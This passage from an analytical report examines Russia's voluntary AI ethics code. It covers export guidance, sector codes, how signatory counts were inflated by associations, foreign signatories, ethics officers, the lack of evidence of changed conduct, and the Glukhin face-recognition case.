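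Under the full text, also from AI Alliance Russia, a developer should not export its AI if it knows a foreign customer will use it for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. If the developer has well-founded fears of such uses, or of any other military use, it should apply to the state's Export Control Commission and wait for permission. A developer could therefore sell to a foreign army with the state's approval.

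An appendix lists 22 warning signs, such as a customer who uses a post office box or offers to pay cash at an inflated price. Several come from trade in physical goods, including unsuitable packaging and unusual shipping routes. The declaration does not treat online access as an export if the foreign customer cannot modify the system without the developer's agreement. This excludes most chatbots, because companies usually offer them as online services.

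Like the code, the export declaration is voluntary, but it probably has more influence because it directs companies to a state body that can refuse permission. It is also based on a 1999 export control law, which applies whether or not a company signs.

### Medicine and education

The commission decided to create its medical working group in July 2023, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance will address ethical issues* (2023). Organisations later signed a code for medicine on 25 April, almost certainly in 2025, judging by the signing's place in the Alliance's list of events. The code has 30 signatories, according to AI Alliance Russia's *Code of Ethics in the field of AI in medicine and healthcare*.

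The Health Ministry and the Alliance are now merging their approaches in a joint code. They presented a first draft in June 2026, as AI Alliance Russia's *At the conference “Ethics of Scientific Research and Global Social Transformations”* (2026) reported. The draft keeps doctors in the lead on clinical decisions and provides for telling patients about the use of AI. The drafters, mainly from medical universities and the ministry's own specialists, invited patient associations to comment once the draft was ready. This still improves on the general code, whose drafting had no separate place for patients. The Alliance promised a final version for August 2026, but in September its website still carried the draft.

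In November 2025 AI Alliance Russia published a draft annex to the code that covers schools and universities. It calls for a procedure to assess whether an AI system is suitable, effective and ethically acceptable before the system affects students and researchers.

### The advisory council

A newer advisory council combines the commission's members with religious representatives. The Alliance's list of events suggests that the council dates from late 2025 or early 2026. AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* names 30 members, including all 22 of the commission's members and its executive secretary, but not its observer. The other seven are five people from Russian Orthodox institutions, a mufti and a rabbi.

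The council has its own form for moral questions about technology. The council could become more important under the 2026 AI law, because someone will have to decide how the law's requirement about traditional values applies to chatbots. For now it only advises, and it has added only religious views to the commission's range.

### A separate text on AI agents

A recent set of rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, came from a different body, the Council on Generative Software Development. Members of the council and the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, signed the manifesto at AI Journey on 27 November 2026, according to Kommersant's *На AI Journey подписали манифест о применении ИИ-агентов в разработке ПО* (2026). Kirill Menshov, a senior vice-president of Sberbank, chairs the council.

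The manifesto covers agents that help write software. A person sets the goal, decides what the agent may do, accepts the result and can stop the work at any time. Companies that join must use shared terms and calculate their metrics in the same way. This could make the companies easier to compare than the ethics code does, although it is too early to know whether they will publish the results.

### How the commission measures its work

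The commission's rules also require an annual report on how signatories are carrying out the code, and they direct the working group on effectiveness to write and apply compliance criteria. The group's members come from organisations such as Sberbank, Skolkovo and MIPT, so signatories would largely be assessing one another. The Alliance has published model rules for signatories' ethics officers and internal ethics committees, but its list of events mentions no annual report or assessment of a signatory.

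In July 2024 Neznamov summed up the commission's first two years. According to AI Alliance Russia, his summary included more than 20 signing rounds, new members, the two declarations, the published recommendations and the coming White Paper. It did not mention any product that a company had changed, delayed or withdrawn because of the code.

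## Who has signed and what signing has changed

The Alliance usually measures the code's success by the number of signatories, which grew from about 20 in October 2021 to 1,294 in April 2026, the latest available total. But about half of the organisations counted at the end of 2024 had joined through an industry association and had no role in carrying out the code.

### The count over time

Organisations were slow to sign at first. According to TASS's *Over 100 organizations will sign Code on AI ethics* (2021), Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko predicted at the October 2021 signing that more than 100 state, commercial and scientific organisations would sign by the end of the year. After AI Journey that November, the total was about 30. The four 2022 signing rounds for which AI Alliance Russia gives a number added 55 more, so the code probably reached 100 signatories about a year later than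 he predicted.

| Date | Signatories | Foreign signatories |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 30 | not given |
| 2023 | over 200 | not given |
| July 2024 | over 380 | not given |
| September 2024 | 820 | 27 |
| June 2025 | over 900 | over 80 |
| April 2026 | 1,294 | not given |

All these figures come from the Alliance, and they aren't always consistent. In July 2024 the AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024) put the total at more than 380, although the Alliance had already announced more than 400 earlier that summer.

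### The jump of September 2024

The total more than doubled on 18 September 2024, when 423 organisations joined at a technology congress. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) explains that RUSSOFT, which represents software companies, and ALRII, an association of AI laboratories, joined and brought in their members. The members became "associate" signatories, a new status for organisations that declare that they adhere to the code but cannot take part in the system of ethics officers or in the commission's work. Ten other organisations signed separately that day.

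The public register does not appear to name these associates. In November 2024, AI Alliance Russia's published lists had 325 Russian organisations and 42 foreign ones, and a list from March had 58 state bodies. These add up to 425 entries, while the Alliance's announcements imply a total of about 846 by then. The difference of 421 is almost exactly the size of the September intake. RUSSOFT and ALRII are on the register themselves, but the hundreds of companies that joined through them almost certainly make up the difference.

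It is also unclear from the announcement whether each of these companies decided to join or the associations signed for all their members without asking them individually.

The difference between full and associate signatories mattered little to those who cited the figure. At the ceremony, Senator Irina Rukavishnikova said that the growing number of participants made the code's norms "universal" and that these norms might become the basis for federal laws. *Russia* (2024), by the data regulation tracking service DataGuidance, reported 423 signatories but did not mention associates.

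Associations may also explain much of the growth since June 2025. The total rose by roughly 300 to 400 in ten months, but the code's website lists only one signing in that period, on 17 September, when 73 organisations joined, including three associations. If those associations brought in their members as RUSSOFT did, those members would account for most of the remaining increase, but the Alliance has not broken down the total of 1,294.

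### Companies and universities

The full signatories include most of the important companies in Russian AI. Sber and Yandex, which make the country's best-known language models, signed on the first day, as did VK and MTS. The online marketplace Ozon signed in May 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at RIF 2024* (2024). T-Bank signed that October. The October 2025 register from AI Alliance Russia also lists specialised developers such as Cognitive Pilot, which makes self-driving systems, and several makers of medical AI.

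Many other large signatories mainly use AI rather than develop it, including Gazprom, Russian Railways, the metals company Norilsk Nickel, and the banks VTB and Gazprombank. Covering them is useful because a bank that buys a credit model can do as much harm with it as the developer can.

About 70 of the 453 Russian entries on the register are universities, colleges or research institutes, judging by their names. The Alliance recruited many of them at regional forums. In Tomsk, a university city in Siberia, ten organisations signed in one round in 2022. They are probably the ten consecutive Tomsk names on the register, which belong to five universities, two research centres and three companies.

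Small firms account for most of the recent growth. The Russian list gained 128 entries between November 2024 and October 2025, mostly little-known limited companies, along with two sole traders. Many have names that sound like AI start-ups, such as Siberian Neural Networks and AI Deepfake. To join, a firm only has to fill in a form, sign it and send it to the Alliance. It can then describe itself as part of the same community as Sber.

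Some signatories, such as a puppet theatre and a planetarium in Volgograd, have little obvious connection with AI. They may use AI tools, and the code applies to users, but the register lists only names, so it doesn't show what AI a signatory builds or uses.

The number of entries also overstates the number of independent decisions to join. The Federal Medical-Biological Agency is on the state list, and four of its medical centres have their own entries among the Russian organisations. Sber, its medical AI company and its property service each have separate entries. Rosatom's training academy appears twice.

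### State bodies

The AI Alliance's *Federal executive agencies* (March 2024) lists 41 federal bodies and 17 regional and city ones, though one regional entry is a duplicate. The federal bodies include the ministries of economic development, transport, labour and industry, and the tax, customs and bailiff services. Many of these make decisions about individuals that an AI system could influence, such as whom to audit or whose goods to inspect.

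Neither the interior ministry, which runs the police, nor the digital development ministry is on the list. However, the list is now dated. The AI Alliance's *The signing ceremony of the AI Code of Ethics* (2024) reported that Sverdlovsk's regional government joined in October 2024, and others may have joined since.

Signatures from state bodies probably mean less than signatures from companies, because the commission cannot review how government bodies apply the code.

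### Foreign signatories

Few foreign organisations signed at first, but the number then grew quickly. Fifteen companies joined at a Russia–Africa forum in 2023, and eight more foreign companies signed in October 2024, according to the AI Alliance's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024). The largest group of foreign signatories that the Alliance has announced joined in June 2025, when 33 organisations from 22 countries signed at the Global Digital Forum in Nizhny Novgorod.

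No major foreign AI developer is on AI Alliance Russia's June 2025 list. The list covers nearly 40 countries, but not the United States or China, where the leading developers are based. Baidu, which answered the commission's questions about self-driving cars, has not signed.

Most of the foreign signatories are small companies, universities and associations, many of them in Africa. About ten are from Belarus, including a bank that carries Sber's name. Others include:

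- the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute
- the Havana Science and Technology Park
- the University of Lisbon School of Law
- the Serbian Artificial Intelligence Association
- an association of electric vehicle drivers
- an events management company

A few of these signatories could have some influence on AI policy in their home countries, but an events company's signature adds little to AI governance anywhere. The list also includes a ministry of communication and technology, the clearest case of a foreign government body joining.

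The organisers describe this as a large international success. The Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025) called the code a "global focal point" and one of the world's most comprehensive and practical ethical documents. The AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) said the code sets international standards. In the same release, Neznamov said the "massive accession of new countries" confirmed global demand for ethical standards.

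The register supports the more modest claim that organisations, not countries, joined. The Alliance counted over 80 foreign "companies", but its list has 84 entries, including at least four duplicates, and many of the rest are not companies. That leaves at most about 80 foreign signatories. An international standard also needs people to apply it, and the register doesn't show whether a university in Uganda or a start-up in Indonesia has changed anything since signing.

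Foreign interest in the code may still be real, since some signatories have done more than sign. The code's website lists an International Expert Council of 40 members from 23 countries, headed jointly by a Saudi consultant and a Russian academic. The council is preparing a document on how different cultures apply ethical principles to AI. Many of its members come from foreign signatories, so it gives some of those signatories a say that they don't have on the commission, whose members are all Russian.

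Commercial motives probably matter as well. RUSSOFT's president, Valentin Makarov, said in 2024 that Russian companies could not become leaders by selling AI only in their relatively small home market. He wanted partnerships with the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India and China, and common systems of AI standards. He saw joining the code as proof that the industry was ready for this. A small foreign firm might similarly sign to show Russian partners that it wants to do business.

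### Ethics officers in practice

On the day of the signing, Anna Serebryanikova, president of Russia's Big Data Association, told TASS (2021) that signing could lead an organisation to make internal changes, such as appointing an ethics officer, setting up an ethics commission or adopting company principles. She said that companies and the government needed new processes, and that codes would hardly improve life without practical application.

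Appointing ethics officers is the main procedure the code introduces. Global Digital Forum wrote that each signatory appoints one, but this cannot be true of the associates, who have no part in the system. Associates made up about half of all signatories in September 2024.

Full signatories are supposed to have an officer, and some clearly do, because the officers elect the commission. But the register does not name them, and the Alliance's announcement of the July 2024 election did not give the turnout, which would have been a simple measure of how many officers are active. The job can also vary widely between signatories. An officer at Sber could have a staff and access to the teams that build the models, while a sole trader who signs the code presumably has to do the job himself.

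Fewer than 100 people belong to the commission's seven working groups, which gives a rough idea of how many take an active part. Some belong to several groups. Neznamov is in four, and so is Elena Suragina, who represented MTS. Other officers may be doing useful work inside their own organisations, but drafting shared guidance depends on a small group of people, in which Sberbank, Yandex, MTS and a few universities are prominent.

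Internal ethics commissions are optional, and the Alliance's announcements don't give the number of signatories that have one. Company principles are easier to find but hard to attribute to the code, since some signatories, such as Sber and Yandex, had theirs before they signed. The best evidence of the code's effect would be a company that wrote its first principles or set up its first ethics commission after signing and could explain why.

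### Changed conduct

The Alliance's announcements contain no evidence that signing has changed how companies build or use AI. They give the numbers of organisations, countries and documents. The code's website gives the total of 1,294 but no compliance rate from the working group on effectiveness. Savvina's comparison of ethics codes covers their wording, not what signatories do.

Compliance alone would not prove much about the effect of signing, because a company can follow the code without having changed its practices. The self-driving company Evocargo is a signatory, for example, but its practice of braking first predates the commission's guidance, so the guidance can't have caused it.

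Companies that already care about AI ethics are probably more likely to sign, so signatories might behave better than other companies even if the code had no effect. To isolate the code's effect, a researcher would need to compare signatories with similar companies that had not joined, before and after the signing. For the bank's credit model, the researcher could check whether banks that joined began testing for age bias sooner than those that did not. The large number of late joiners would help with this comparison. T-Bank, for instance, signed three years after Sber. But the researcher would also need access to internal tests, which few banks would give.

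The Alliance also holds an awards ceremony for AI ethics, first in 2023 and again in 2024. The awards are little evidence of how the average signatory behaves and no evidence of how the worst ones do, though such awards can spread good practice and the winners may deserve them.

### Face recognition in the Moscow metro

One well-documented misuse of AI in Russia happened before the code existed. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a political activist. Police identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition, and held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression.

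The arrest came two years before the first signatures, so the case can't show whether the code changed anyone's conduct. It is still a test of whether the code now covers this kind of use.

The public bodies most relevant to such a case do not appear to have joined. Neither the Moscow metro nor the city's IT department is on the October 2025 register, and the state list of March 2024 does not include the interior ministry or any Moscow city authority.

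Some Russian face-recognition companies have signed the code. VisionLabs was on the register by November 2024 and probably joined much earlier, judging by its place near the top. NtechLab joined between November 2024 and October 2025. Neither entry is evidence that the company's products were involved when police used face recognition against Glukhin.

The commission does not seem to have discussed the judgment or police use of face recognition. The list of events on the code's website includes no statement on either, although the commission could have discussed them without announcing it.

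A complaint against a signatory that supplied such a system would have a better chance than one about the police. The code excludes only military AI, so it probably covers police systems. Clause 2.3 covers foreseeable consequences, and after the judgment a supplier can easily foresee the use of face recognition against peaceful protesters. But the supplier could reply that the police chose how to use the system and that Russian courts had upheld Glukhin's conviction. The commission would then have to decide whether a use that Russian courts accept can still be unethical. Its members, many of whom work for the state or for companies close to it, would have little reason to decide that it can.
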